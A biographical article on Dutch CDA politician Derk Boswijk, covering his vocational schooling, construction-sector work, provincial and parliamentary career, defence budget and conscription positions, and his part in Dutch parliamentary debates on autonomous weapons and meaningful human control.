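# Derk Boswijk: Dutch defence politician, CDA member of parliament and State Secretary for Defence

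## Who is Derk Boswijk, and what did he do before entering parliament?

Derk Boswijk (born in Woerden in 1989) is a Dutch politician of the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA). Since 23 February 2026 he has been State Secretary for Defence, the junior of the two political posts at the Ministry of Defence. Before that he sat for almost five years in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, where he spoke for his party on defence. Before entering national politics he worked in the building trade and was a member of the provincial parliament of Utrecht. He had also trained as an army reserve officer shortly before.

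The CDA is a centre-right party formed in 1980 when one Catholic and two Protestant parties merged. It won 18 seats in the 2025 election and governs with the centrist D66 and the right-wing liberal VVD in a cabinet under Prime Minister Rob Jetten. Together, the three parties do not have a majority. In November 2026 they almost broke up over the 2027 tax plan, but they agreed to go on after four days of talks, as Gore-Langton reported in *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on* (2026). Some online biographies still describe Boswijk as a sitting member of parliament, but he is now State Secretary, according to a Nieuws.nl item of 26 November, *Boswijk 'per ongeluk' positief over negatief stuk over Yeşilgöz* (2026).

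### Member, spokesperson, State Secretary

Each party in the Tweede Kamer divides the subjects of government among its members. The member who gets defence becomes the party's spokesperson (*woordvoerder*) on the subject and speaks for the party in committee debates. The spokesperson also sends the minister written questions, which the minister must answer in writing, and drafts motions, short texts in which the house asks the government to do something or states a view. In a small parliamentary group, one member may cover half a dozen subjects.

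A State Secretary (*staatssecretaris*) is a junior minister who has his own portfolio and answers questions from members of parliament. Boswijk appeared in this new role at a 2026 committee debate on defence personnel. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, eleven members attended, his colleague Van Lanschot spoke for the CDA, and Boswijk sat at the chair's right hand to reply for the government. He could not also have remained a member, because everyone who joined the cabinet first gave up their main post and all their other posts, paid and unpaid, according to the prime minister's letter to parliament of 2 March, published on the site 1848 (2026).

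A State Secretary has less power than a minister. The State Secretary looks after part of a minister's field, but is not a member of the Council of Ministers and has no vote there, according to the encyclopedia article *Minister without portfolio (Netherlands)*. At Defence, the minister also decides in writing what the State Secretary may deal with. The decision for Boswijk's predecessor, Gijs Tuinman, published in the government gazette Staatscourant as *Vaststelling taak Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2025), gave him his tasks "within the limits" of the minister's policy. Boswijk's minister is Dilan Yeşilgöz of the VVD. Her job includes moving the country towards the NATO spending target of 3.5% of GDP, with a budget of €19 billion, according to DutchNews.nl's *Rob Jetten's team* (2026).

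Boswijk's office goes by several names in English. The royal decree appointing him, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Besluit houdende benoeming van D.G. Boswijk tot Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), names him State Secretary for Defence. DutchNews.nl (2026) lists him as a "junior minister" in the new cabinet, and the government's English-language profile, Government of the Netherlands' *Derk Boswijk*, calls him "Minister for Arms Procurement and Personnel". The last title describes much of his work, but his portfolio also includes the defence industry, IT and innovation.

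### From vocational school to a master's degree

Dutch children go to different kinds of secondary school from about the age of twelve, and the kind of school largely determines where they can study next. The six-year *vwo* leads to a research university. The five-year *havo* leads to higher professional education (*hbo*) at a university of applied sciences. The four-year *vmbo* is prevocational, and most of its pupils go on to *mbo*, vocational training for trades, office work, care work and technical jobs. Students with an mbo diploma at the highest level can go on to an hbo degree, but this route takes longer.

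Boswijk attended vmbo at the Driestar College in Gouda from 2001 to 2005, on the more academic side of that school type, according to *Derk Boswijk*, a profile by the Nationale Politieke Index, a site that ranks members of parliament. He then did his mbo at ROC ASA in Utrecht from 2005 to 2009 and an hbo degree at the Hogeschool van Amsterdam from 2009 to 2013. He took twelve years to get from the start of secondary school to a bachelor's-level degree, three more than a havo pupil who never repeats a year.

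The House of Representatives' English biography, *Derk Boswijk*, lists his subjects as "engineering" at mbo and "Industrial Engineering & Management" at hbo. The Nationale Politieke Index gives narrower Dutch names, *bouwkunde* (the design and construction of buildings) for the first and *bouwtechnische bedrijfskunde* (roughly, business management for the construction industry) for the second. He trained in how buildings are drawn, approved and paid for, not in electronics, software or weapons, so the English terms don't indicate a technical background in military systems.

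In 2013 and 2014 Boswijk took a pre-master's in public administration at Leiden University. A pre-master's is a bridging programme, usually for graduates of universities of applied sciences (hbo) who want to enter an academic master's. His official biography lists no Leiden master's after it. From 2017 to 2019 he took a master's in urban and area development at Hogeschool Utrecht and Saxion Hogeschool, both universities of applied sciences. By then he worked in property development and sat in the provincial parliament, and the degree was relevant to both. In January 2025 he became an external doctoral candidate at Utrecht University, a role for people who write a dissertation without holding a post there.

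Boswijk drew on his own vmbo and mbo schooling when he ran for the Tweede Kamer in 2021, arguing that its members paid too little attention to people with a vocational education. From 2022 until October 2025 he sat on the advisory council of MBO Utrecht, a vocational college.

### Bosons and Heyen Beheer

Boswijk started work the year he left secondary school, as an assistant at Korver Makelaars, an estate agent's in Mijdrecht. In 2006, while he was an mbo student, he founded Ingenieursbureau Bosons, an engineering firm that specialised in building permits and architectural drawings. He owned it for ten years, including throughout his hbo degree and his pre-master's at Leiden.

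In 2016 Boswijk moved to Heyen Beheer, a property investment firm, as a project developer, and also set up a consultancy under his own name. He left Heyen Beheer when he entered the Tweede Kamer in 2021.

### The provincial parliament of Utrecht

In March 2015 Boswijk won a seat in the provincial parliament of Utrecht, where he stood sixth on the CDA's list (Kiesraad, *definitieve kandidatenlijsten ps2015 utrecht*, 2015). Each of the twelve Dutch provinces has an elected parliament, called the Provinciale Staten, whose members serve part-time alongside a job. The provinces deal mostly with land use, nature, regional roads and public transport, and have no say in defence.

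In his first term he was the CDA's spokesperson on the economy, the environment and the energy transition. He worked for better rural internet connections and wanted the province to do more for family businesses. In June 2018 the party chose him to head its list for the next election. After that election, in March 2019, he became leader of the CDA group and took on administration and finance while keeping the energy transition.

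As leader, he first had to decide which parties the CDA should govern with. GroenLinks, a green left-wing party, led the talks because it had won more votes than the VVD, though the same number of seats. Its negotiator, Bram van Ojik, concluded that a coalition of GroenLinks, CDA, D66, the Labour party PvdA and the small ChristenUnie had the best chance. According to Agraaf's *Utrecht verkent centrum-links college met CDA en GroenLinks*, Boswijk told a reporter that his party would have preferred to join the VVD and the right-wing populist Forum for Democracy, with D66 or the PvdA, for example, as a fourth partner. That had proved impossible, and the CDA was willing to discuss terms with the left. The five parties went on to govern the province.

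So he spent his two years as group leader defending an executive that had been his second choice. The nitrogen crisis began almost immediately. In May 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down the national scheme that authorities had used to approve building and farming projects that release nitrogen near protected nature, and permits stalled nationwide. Boswijk knew the subject from ten years of working on permits, and he continued to deal with it in The Hague, where he was at first also his party's spokesperson on agriculture.

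Boswijk looked back on that start in *CDA bijdrage Zomernota*, his September 2020 speech on the province's summer budget paper. He said the nitrogen crisis had broken out just after the coalition agreement, followed by the coronavirus, in an organisation that already needed many repairs. Boswijk, whose party was in the coalition, praised the executive for working on doggedly. But he also gave a "profit warning" that more things would go wrong, and cited the emergency debate the members had just held as an example.

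Boswijk opened his speech on the 2020 budget, *Inbreng CDA Begroting 2020* (2019), with a digression on the history of the world's population. He began with the census of the emperor Augustus, when roughly 200 million people were alive, then moved to the plague of 1346 to 1351, which killed some 75 million, and the first billion around 1800. His books from before 2021 also reflect his interest in history. *Zoon van een emigrant* ("Son of an emigrant", 2014) draws on the letters of a man who left for the United States in 1913, and *Waarom ik vertrok* ("Why I left", 2017) is a historical novel based on the same letters. *Theodore Roosevelt: De progressieve populist* (2020) is about the American president.

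### Reserve officer

His working life had no connection to the armed forces until 2019, when he began the initial training for reserve officers at the Royal Military Academy. He finished it in 2020.

Reservists serve in the armed forces, often alongside an ordinary job with a second employer. VNG's *handreiking reservisten bij gemeenten* (2019), a guide for local authorities from the association of Dutch municipalities, put their number at just over 5,000 in the year Boswijk started. The forces use them for extra capacity and for expertise that is scarce in the regular organisation, such as medical, economic or administrative knowledge. Their work ranges from one-day duties, some of them ceremonial, to missions abroad, which generally last four to six months.

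Boswijk told the newspaper *AD* in July 2020 that becoming a soldier had been his boyhood dream. At the time, he was a politician on weekdays and a reservist at weekends. He was a second lieutenant in the Royal Netherlands Army that year, according to *Derk Boswijk MP*, a profile by the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), an international network of legislators. His House of Representatives biography still lists him as an officer "in training" from 2019, but that entry seems not to have been updated.

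Second lieutenant is the lowest officer rank in the Dutch army, and Boswijk's official biographies list no deployment. The training gave him some first-hand knowledge of the army and a personal tie to it before he had any political responsibility for defence. It did not make him a military professional, and it is little evidence of what he knew about weapons technology at the time.

The CDA placed him fourteenth on its list for the Tweede Kamer election of March 2021, and he won a seat. He left the provincial parliament on 14 April.

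## How did he become the CDA's defence spokesperson, and what did he do in that role?

Boswijk had defence in his portfolio from his first year in the Tweede Kamer until he joined the government. His other subjects changed several times, mostly because the CDA group shrank and had to redistribute its work. He kept his seat as the party lost seats because he moved far enough up its candidate list.

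### Three elections

| Election | Place on the CDA list | Personal votes | CDA seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 14th | 1,603 | 15 |
| November 2023 | 3rd | 3,217 | 5 |
| October 2025 | 3rd | 7,157 | 18 |

Dutch voters pick one candidate from a party's list. The party's seats then go to its candidates in list order, unless someone lower down wins enough personal votes to move ahead, which has taken roughly 17,000 in recent elections. Boswijk never received even half that many, so he owed his seat each time to his place on the list. He was fourteenth in 2021, which was only just high enough for a seat and would have been far too low in 2023.

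Between those two elections he ran the CDA's national campaigns for the municipal elections of 2022 and the provincial elections of 2023. In the provincial elections the party took 6.6% of the vote, down from 11.1% four years earlier. Boswijk called the result rubbish and said the CDA's story was not getting across. When the cabinet fell that July, party leader Wopke Hoekstra announced that he would not lead the list again, and Boswijk applied to succeed him. The party board nominated Henri Bontenbal instead. Boswijk endorsed him and was third on the party's list in the November election. Two years later, when the party recovered to 18 seats, he was third again and more than doubled his personal vote.

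### From farmland to foreign affairs

At first Boswijk spoke for the CDA on agriculture as well as defence, and for a while agriculture brought him more attention. In July 2021 he presented a plan that broke with the party's past as the farmers' ally. In it, the CDA accepted that the country needed fewer farm animals to halve nitrogen emissions by 2030, though it did not make a smaller herd a goal in itself. His own contribution was *landschapsgrond* ("landscape land"), a new category between farmland and nature, where farmers would keep fewer animals and earn part of their living from looking after the land. The plan called for €1.5 to €2 billion a year in public money for this and other measures. He defended it at a farmers' protest the next day, and the idea went into the next coalition agreement. In 2022 he complained that the cabinet had planned its cuts for farming in far more detail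 than those for other sectors.

Near the end of his first term, he gave up agriculture and took on foreign affairs, climate and energy. After the 2023 election, he was one of five CDA MPs and covered defence, foreign affairs, foreign trade, development cooperation, justice and security. His committees over the years included Defence, Foreign Affairs, European Affairs, Agriculture, Economic Affairs and Climate, and Infrastructure. He was also vice-chair of the contact group for relations with the United States.

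Boswijk belonged to the Dutch delegation to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, where legislators from member states discuss alliance policy but cannot make binding decisions. The travel declarations of the House of Representatives list 26 trips he made abroad between October 2021 and December 2025, half of them for this assembly. He travelled with the defence committee to visit Dutch troops in Romania and to see Operation Interflex, the British-led programme that trains Ukrainian recruits. In February 2022 he joined the board of the Atlantic Commission, a Dutch body that promotes debate about NATO.

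His book *Honger & oorlog* ("Hunger & war") came out the same year. The title refers to the two subjects he then covered in parliament, and according to its subtitle, the book explains why one-liners do not solve complex problems. His membership of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China fits a concern he raised in his first defence budget speech, when he said China launched as many ships each year as the whole Dutch fleet contained. In October 2024 he spent a week in Taiwan with the committee for foreign trade and development.

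### Kabul

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, less than five months after Boswijk entered parliament. He urged the government to evacuate all Afghans who had worked for the Dutch army and were now threatened by the Taliban, and he stayed in contact with people there to help them leave. He called the evacuation a "clusterfuck". The CDA was part of the cabinet responsible for it, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* compared him to Pieter Omtzigt, a former CDA member known for challenging governments that included his own party.

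Boswijk pressed for an outside inquiry, and in September the cabinet agreed to one. When it chose Frank de Grave, a VVD politician and former defence minister, as chair, Boswijk wrote on Twitter that De Grave was not independent. He dropped this objection within weeks. In the defence budget debate of 10 November, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *20e vergadering* (2021), Kati Piri of the Labour party PvdA, who had campaigned for the inquiry with him, asked whether he would support her motion to block the appointment. He said no, explaining that he had tweeted too fast and had apologised. He added that some twenty years had passed since De Grave was minister, and that former ministers had led such committees before because they knew which questions to ask. Caroline van der Plas of the farmers' party BBB suspected that his party had called him to order, which he denied.

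In the same debate he also disagreed with most of the house about the war itself. He said that the West should have stayed in Afghanistan for about two generations, as it had in Germany after 1945, until most people there could read and write. Jeroen van Wijngaarden of the VVD answered that soldiers in Germany had not driven over roadside bombs and were there to face an outside enemy, the Soviet Union. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party (SP) pointed out that Boswijk had never proposed staying another forty years. Boswijk replied that the CDA had asked the cabinet in May whether leaving was wise. The cabinet had answered that it was not abandoning the Afghans, and it expected their army to remain stable.

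### The defence budget

Boswijk's main demand in the yearly budget debates was more money, with a legal guarantee that it would last. NATO members had agreed in 2014 to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence, and the Netherlands was well short. In 2021 he asked for a clear path to 2%, and for spending to reach at least the average of the EU's NATO members within the next cabinet's term. When the right-wing populist PVV challenged him, he admitted that the CDA had gone on cutting defence for too long. The cabinet, still in office as a caretaker, had added €1.7 billion a year on the understanding that this would put the basics in order. It had not, and Boswijk asked the minister what guarantee there was this time.

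The opposition asked why he would not settle the matter immediately. Piri proposed raising soldiers' pay in the budget under debate, but Boswijk said such spending belonged in the ongoing coalition talks, where parties could weigh it against other priorities. He added that a motion on the 2% would be for show, which Van der Plas called an insult to members who table motions. Van Dijk objected that reaching the average would take €4 billion, while the CDA's election programme had set aside €1.1 billion. Boswijk put the figure at €1.5 billion and blamed the gap on the pandemic, which had shrunk other countries' economies and distorted the average. That explanation is weak, because the same defence budget is a larger share of GDP when the economy is smaller, which raises the average.

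The coalition talks, and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, added about €5 billion a year to the defence budget. Boswijk worried about what would happen once the war was over. The CDA had already proposed putting the 2% norm into law, partly so that citizens could go to court if a government fell short, as climate campaigners had done. He now backed a bill to do this from the CDA, the VVD and the SGP, a small orthodox Protestant party. In the debate of 16 November 2022, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Begroting Defensie 2023*, he argued that voters notice a loss of purchasing power at once but forget about security in peacetime, and that 2% was "a floor, not a ceiling". Sietse Fritsma of the PVV called the percentage arbitrary and the law a blank cheque, since it fixed the amount without specifying what the money was for.

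By December 2024 the government had budgeted for 2%, and the argument had narrowed to whether a law was still necessary. Jimme Nordkamp of GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint group of the green left and Labour, supported the spending but doubted that it needed a statute. He thought the commitment should come from the parties in parliament, which must keep weighing such choices. According to the Tweede Kamer's *31e vergadering* (2024), Boswijk reminded him that his group had wanted to cut €2 billion from defence about two weeks before the invasion, and argued that a group that had changed its position so quickly could reverse it again. Boswijk had the better evidence, since decades of well-meaning majorities, his own party among them, had left the country below the norm.

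In that debate he was already considering a norm above 2%. He described a fictional Russian attack on the Baltic states in which Washington stays silent. European forces have no satellites of their own to show where the Russians are, and their F-35 fighters cannot refuel in the air. After three days Russian air defences keep the jets away, and after five they run out of ammunition. He said the shortages were real and that Europe had run into the same ones in Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011. He asked the minister whether a 3% norm was now unavoidable. Sarah Dobbe of the SP had objected earlier that day that a higher norm could come at the expense of pensions and care.

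### "Incomplete" information

His sharpest clash with a minister came in 2022, over whether the army met NATO's requirements. NATO regularly reviews whether each member supplies the forces it has promised, and for years it had asked the Netherlands for stronger medium and heavy brigades, the army formations that fight at close range with armoured vehicles. Boswijk had raised this twice that year. Defence minister Kajsa Ollongren of D66 had answered that the country largely met the requirements, and he was left with the impression that a joint tank battalion with Germany covered the gap. In November the television programme *Zembla* revealed a far more critical draft review, which the ministry had received by July. Boswijk told the programme that the minister had not fully informed parliament.

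That is a grave charge in Dutch politics, and it was unusual coming from a coalition party. The VVD's Peter Valstar said that parliament received these reviews every two years and that earlier ones had found the same problems. Alexander Hammelburg of D66 called Boswijk's words out of all proportion. Van Dijk told him either to withdraw them or to force the minister to resign. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, Boswijk refused to do either. He said that he meant his words, but that the armed forces needed stable policy and he wanted to hear the minister first. Valstar was right that the findings were not new, but the complaint was about the minister's reassurance, which the draft did contradict.

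Boswijk said that parliament should not choose weapons, but he made a partial exception for submarines. The CDA had long wanted Dutch companies to have a large part in designing and building the replacements for the ageing Walrus class. In 2021 Salima Belhaj of D66 had warned that members who kept adding wishes would end up with a Volvo fitted with Ferrari parts. Boswijk also defended private investment in the arms industry. Van Dijk objected that pension funds seek profit and that arms makers sell to countries such as Saudi Arabia. Boswijk answered that governments had never made all their own weapons, and that without Western manufacturers the Netherlands would have to buy from the countries it might need protection from.

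### Conscription

The Netherlands stopped calling up conscripts in the 1990s but never abolished conscription. The armed forces have since relied on volunteers, but they have too few, and in 2021 they had almost 10,000 vacancies. Boswijk's first proposals, made in that year's budget debate, were mild: a day for all 18-year-olds to get to know the armed forces, and a course for civilian leaders on the Finnish model. He said he wanted some form of national service, but that this need not mean bringing back the draft.

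After the invasion of Ukraine he went further and argued for selective conscription as in Sweden. There, young people fill in a questionnaire about their health and willingness to serve, and the armed forces test some of them and call up a small share. Those selected are legally required to serve, but the forces need so few that they can mostly take people who want to go. The ministry said in April 2022 that it was looking at the Swedish system. The cabinet instead took up a voluntary year of service, the *dienjaar*, which Boswijk welcomed that November, saying he had asked for it a year before.

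Two years later, in December 2024, Boswijk no longer thought voluntary recruitment was enough. He said voluntary schemes and recruitment films had perhaps brought in a few hundred extra people, when the forces needed thousands. The broadcaster RTL had just reported on an internal defence document about compulsory forms of service. Boswijk was pleased that someone in the ministry was considering compulsory service, but annoyed that the ministry's press office and the country's top general had hurried to play down the document. He gave his colleagues a booklet on compulsory service by the CDA's research institute.

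In the same debate, Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie, who had met Boswijk on the reserve officers' course in 2020, called the service year a success and said the bottleneck was a shortage of training places. Christianne van der Wal of the VVD said the forces were turning applicants away for lack of room. This is a serious problem for Boswijk's case for conscription, because conscripts also need instructors and beds. Conscription could fill the ranks only after the ministry expanded its training, and he offered no plan for that in his speech. He returned to conscription as State Secretary, when he had the means to act on it.

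### The shortage of commandos

In the same speech, Boswijk complained that the government's new defence white paper left out the special forces. He thought Russia and China would probably avoid open battle and try to destabilise other countries, for example in Africa. He saw these small units as the most useful military response. Eleven days later the newspaper *AD* reported that too few new commandos were joining.

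On 20 December he sent State Secretary Gijs Tuinman nine written questions, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (Boswijk, 2024). He asked for figures on experienced commandos who were leaving early, and whether a special allowance, under discussion for about sixteen years, could keep them. He also wanted faster purchasing, with a fixed contact and a separate budget for special forces at the ministry's procurement organisation. According to the questions, Tuinman had promised at a committee meeting on personnel and equipment in October to consider the allowance in his plans for keeping people. Tweede Kamer records show that both men attended that meeting.

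Tuinman answered Boswijk's questions on 27 January 2025. When asked whether it was very important to prevent needless departures, he replied only "yes" (Boswijk and Tuinman, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Defensie*). This committed him to the aim but not to funding it. Boswijk succeeded him as State Secretary for Defence thirteen months later.

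## How did autonomous weapons and AI come into his portfolio?

Boswijk took up the subject of autonomous weapons as part of his defence portfolio. Salima Belhaj of D66 had put it on parliament's agenda in June 2021 with a policy memorandum. That December, states were due to meet in Geneva for a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum in which they had discussed such weapons since 2014. Boswijk sent the minister written questions in November and spoke in two committee debates, in December 2021 and October 2022. Nearly everything he is known to have said about autonomous weapons as a member of parliament comes from those debates.

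### Partial and full autonomy

A partially autonomous weapon system performs some tasks by itself, such as finding or attacking a target, while people keep meaningful control over its use. The Dutch government calls a weapon system fully autonomous if it is not under meaningful human control. *Meaningful human control* broadly means that people keep control over the effects of an attack, but states have not agreed on a precise definition.

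In the debate of 13 December, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021), Henk Kamp of the VVD, then defence minister, used existing weapons to explain the difference. A cruise missile flies to coordinates that a person has entered. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch frigates and the land-based Patriot missile shoot down a type of target, incoming missiles. The Harpy, an Israeli uncrewed aircraft, goes further by flying back and forth over an area, searching for radar signals and destroying the station that sends them.

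Kamp said a Harpy can still be under meaningful human control if it reports the radar it has found and a person must approve the strike. But it is "a very small step" to load it with algorithms that let it decide alone, which makes it a fully autonomous weapon. Only the software and the orders differ between the two cases, while the aircraft and the target stay the same, so it would be hard to check whether another country was obeying a ban.

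Lisa van Ginneken of D66 asked whether people still have meaningful control if they limit the area, the time and the type of target, but the weapon determines when to attack. Belhaj answered that people could exercise control at many points, from writing the algorithm to the final decision to bomb, and that states still had to agree on how much control was enough. By Van Ginneken's description, even a Harpy that attacks without human approval might count as being under meaningful control, since a person has chosen the area and set it to look for radars.

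### The questions of November 2021

Boswijk sent Kamp five questions on 19 November. He asked whether stopping the development, use and spread of fully autonomous weapons was in the wider interest of Dutch security. He also asked whether Kamp agreed with the International Committee of the Red Cross that new binding rules were necessary to clarify existing law. Because technology was moving fast and new rules would take years to come into force, he asked whether the Netherlands could at least call for formal negotiations at the December conference.

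The questions lean towards regulation, but they don't establish what Boswijk himself thought, because "Do you share the view that" is a standard opening for written questions that members use to make a minister take a position. They also mistakenly give the Arms Trade Treaty as another name for the CCW. The treaty is a separate agreement about international arms sales.

Kamp replied on 10 December, three days before the conference. According to *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (Boswijk and Kamp, 2021), the cabinet rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance. It thought they were already banned in practice because nobody could use them lawfully. It considered existing law sufficient for the time being, and saw little point in arguing for new rules while states disagreed about basic terms such as meaningful human control. It therefore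 rejected negotiations, at least for this conference.

Kamp left room for the Dutch position to change. It rested largely on a 2015 report by two independent advisory bodies, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law. The two bodies had delivered a new report on 8 December, and the cabinet would reconsider its position, taking the Red Cross's appeal into account.

The advisers, who in 2015 had thought a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons unfeasible, now told the government to work actively for an explicit ban. They also wanted stricter international rules for partially autonomous weapons, based on meaningful human control. They recommended more investment in these weapons because the armed forces would need them against opponents who had them. They warned that some states and armed groups would misuse such weapons, and that having them would probably make it easier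 to decide to use force.

### Belhaj's memorandum

The debate on 13 December, the day the conference opened, was about Belhaj's own proposals. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (Belhaj, 2021) had called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons and guarantee human control over the rest. She also wanted the government to specify which steps in choosing a target a person must carry out, and to give no money or support to developing fully autonomous weapons at home, in the EU or in NATO.

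Boswijk objected to the last proposal because such weapons might be necessary to keep the Netherlands safe. He cited the retired general Jan Broeks, who had told the newspaper *NRC* that only automated weapons could react in time to the hypersonic missiles Russia was developing. A cyberattack might also leave a fraction of a second to respond, and only autonomous software could act that fast. He said human intervention was undesirable or perhaps impossible in such cases. He asked Belhaj whether the rules should distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons.

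His point about speed was sound, but it did not really count against her proposal, because Belhaj wanted to end support only for *fully* autonomous weapons, and the Dutch systems that shoot down fast missiles are not fully autonomous. When an attack leaves no time for decisions, people can still make the important ones earlier. The crew of a Goalkeeper decides beforehand where to point it and whether it may fire automatically, and can stop it again. Jeroen van Wijngaarden of the VVD took the argument about speed further, saying that a fully autonomous weapon might be the only defence against a missile flying at nine times the speed of sound.

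Belhaj first suggested that defensive weapons, unlike offensive ones, might not need human control. When Boswijk asked whether he had understood her correctly, she said yes, but asked for time to think. Later in the debate she concluded that the distinction did not matter as long as states agreed on meaningful human control.

Boswijk also doubted that a treaty would achieve much. Between 100 and 150 countries had joined the treaty on cluster munitions, he said, but the countries that made and used those weapons had not. He thought the Netherlands could have more influence through its industry. He said that banks and pension funds were increasingly reluctant to invest in arms makers, and that the West should not depend on others to build new weapons if it wanted to set ethical limits on them. He considered the Netherlands one of the leaders in AI and hoped that using its expertise in the defence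 industry could eventually affect ethical standards elsewhere. He asked whether the government should also encourage work at TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research, which was trying to build human control and society's ethical values into software in advance.

Belhaj agreed about the industry and Dutch AI, but said the Netherlands still had a duty to make agreements with other countries. She argued that this was the time to win support for treaties from as many states as possible, before they began to think they needed the weapons because others had them.

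Kamp's position was closer to Boswijk's. He said Western countries would only weaken themselves if they accepted limits that an opponent ignored, so the Netherlands needed its own industry and research institutes. The government already supported TNO's work. He saw no chance of a treaty for now, because the CCW decides by consensus and eight years of expert talks had not even produced agreed definitions. India, China, Russia and the United States did not want a treaty. Belhaj replied that most states wanted one, including NATO members such as Germany and Norway, and that the Netherlands belonged to a small minority that thought a new treaty unnecessary. Kamp disputed this and placed the Netherlands in a large middle group that would accept a treaty if existing law turned out to have gaps.

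### "Too fast"

Boswijk had no motions of his own in his short second speaking turn, and he expected more debates because the technology was developing so quickly. He said the CDA did not want to put the Dutch armed forces at a disadvantage but always wanted to keep ethics and the human dimension in view.

When Belhaj appealed for support for a ban that same week, Boswijk said he wanted to hear from the cabinet first, because it had people who worked on this all day. The house had decided only the previous Thursday to hold the debate, he said, and he was already supposed to have an opinion. "For me personally that is too fast," he said. Belhaj answered that the advisers had spent five years thinking about it. Boswijk's complaint about the timing, which Kamp shared, was fair, because Stef Blok, then foreign minister, had asked for the new advice in June 2020 and wanted it well before the conference.

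He co-signed two motions by Van Wijngaarden. The first asked the cabinet to take no new position on autonomous weapons until it had responded to the advice and debated it with the house. This seems inconsistent with his November questions, since it would have ruled out a Dutch call for negotiations at the conference he had asked about. In the second, *Motie van het lid Van Wijngaarden c.s*, Van Wijngaarden, Boswijk and colleagues (2021) asked the cabinet to work closely with NATO allies on legal positions and on military research into autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They wanted the allies to agree on a definition of meaningful human control, and NATO to keep its technological superiority. Kamp welcomed this but warned that agreement within NATO would not be easy, because the United States saw the matter differently.

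The next day the house adopted the NATO motion and rejected the one on waiting, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Initiatiefnota-Belhaj over autonome wapensystemen*. The CDA voted for both. Van Ginneken postponed the vote on her three motions. One of them, which Kamp had advised against, asked the government to argue for a treaty ban at the conference.

### The cabinet comes out for a ban

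In June 2022 the next cabinet accepted the advisers' recommendation in full and promised to work internationally for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, for example in a protocol to the CCW. On the ban, this went further than Kamp had predicted, since he had expected the new position only to refine the old one. The Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted only to clarify existing law, according to the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Kabinetsreactie op het AIV/CAVV advies 'Autonome wapensystemen'* (2022).

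The cabinet also protected the interests that Boswijk and Kamp had raised. It called partially autonomous weapons indispensable and wanted a definition narrow enough to exclude the Goalkeeper and the Patriot. It reserved the right to study fully autonomous weapons that opponents might use. It would not adopt a fixed definition of meaningful human control, arguing that a crew facing a missile on the open sea needs a different degree of control from soldiers in a chaotic fight in a crowded city. The cabinet did accept the advisers' criteria, such as limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of use, as a good starting point for rules. It also agreed that people must always be able to trace and explain the models and data behind the AI in such weapons.

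### October 2022: only with NATO

Boswijk gave his fullest account of his views on 5 October 2022, when four members discussed this response with foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren. He began with Ukraine, where people were crowdfunding consumer drones, adapting them slightly to bomb Russian trenches, and streaming the attacks to raise money for more. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), he saw a great risk in this, because drug gangs and terrorists could now obtain technology that only states had until recently. He also asked how the West could keep China from overtaking it in AI, a field led by civilian companies.

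Boswijk called autonomous weapons a dilemma. He said it might be ethical to renounce them, but questioned how ethical it was to leave a country vulnerable while others invested in them, or to send soldiers into a battle that machines could fight. Belhaj said that this was how arms races worked and that at some point he had to choose. Boswijk replied that he was not against a treaty in principle, but he had in mind the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to scrap their ground-launched medium-range missiles. It had collapsed, he said, because one party did not keep to it. He warned that if the same happened with autonomous weapons while the West had kept its word, the results could be disastrous.

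Jasper van Dijk of the SP asked Boswijk whether he would also leave the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions because other countries used those weapons. Boswijk said no. He therefore accepted that a country could follow a treaty its rivals had not joined, and his objection rested on his belief that autonomous weapons would matter more in a war. That argument is plausible for air defence and drone swarms, but weaker for weapons without meaningful human control, which the Dutch government considered unlawful and did not intend to use even without a treaty.

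He could then imagine allowing certain autonomous weapons for air defence at fixed sites and on ships, because people could not stop a swarm of drones by themselves. Mobile weapons would have different rules. Ten months earlier he had proposed dividing weapons into defensive and offensive, but he now saw little value in this distinction because it depended on how people used them. He had also become less hopeful about Western influence. He said Europe had once set the standard for mobile phones, but he believed China now set it in this field.

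Boswijk's main condition was that the Netherlands should sign a treaty only together with NATO. Van Dijk had suggested taking the initiative with Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland, and Boswijk said he attached less value to Switzerland because it was not in NATO. He didn't want the Netherlands to hold a conference and end up enthusiastic about a plan that NATO rejected. Since the United States opposed a treaty, this condition would have given Washington close to a veto over the Dutch signature. Hoekstra thought the choice between NATO and the UN was almost theoretical because the Netherlands worked with largely the same countries in both, though the seven he named did not include the United States.

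Ollongren agreed with Boswijk about air defence and added mine clearance at sea as a good use of partial autonomy. She also described advice from her ministry's legal review committee on loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until they find a target, much as the Harpy does. The committee had fewer objections to munitions that wait for a person's order to attack than to those that choose and attack a target themselves, even if a person can call off the attack.

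Boswijk ended with the example of the aeroplane. When the First World War broke out, some people feared that aeroplanes would bring about the end of the world. If the West had listened to them, he said, the wrong countries would have had aircraft and the West would have had none.

### Drones and military AI after 2022

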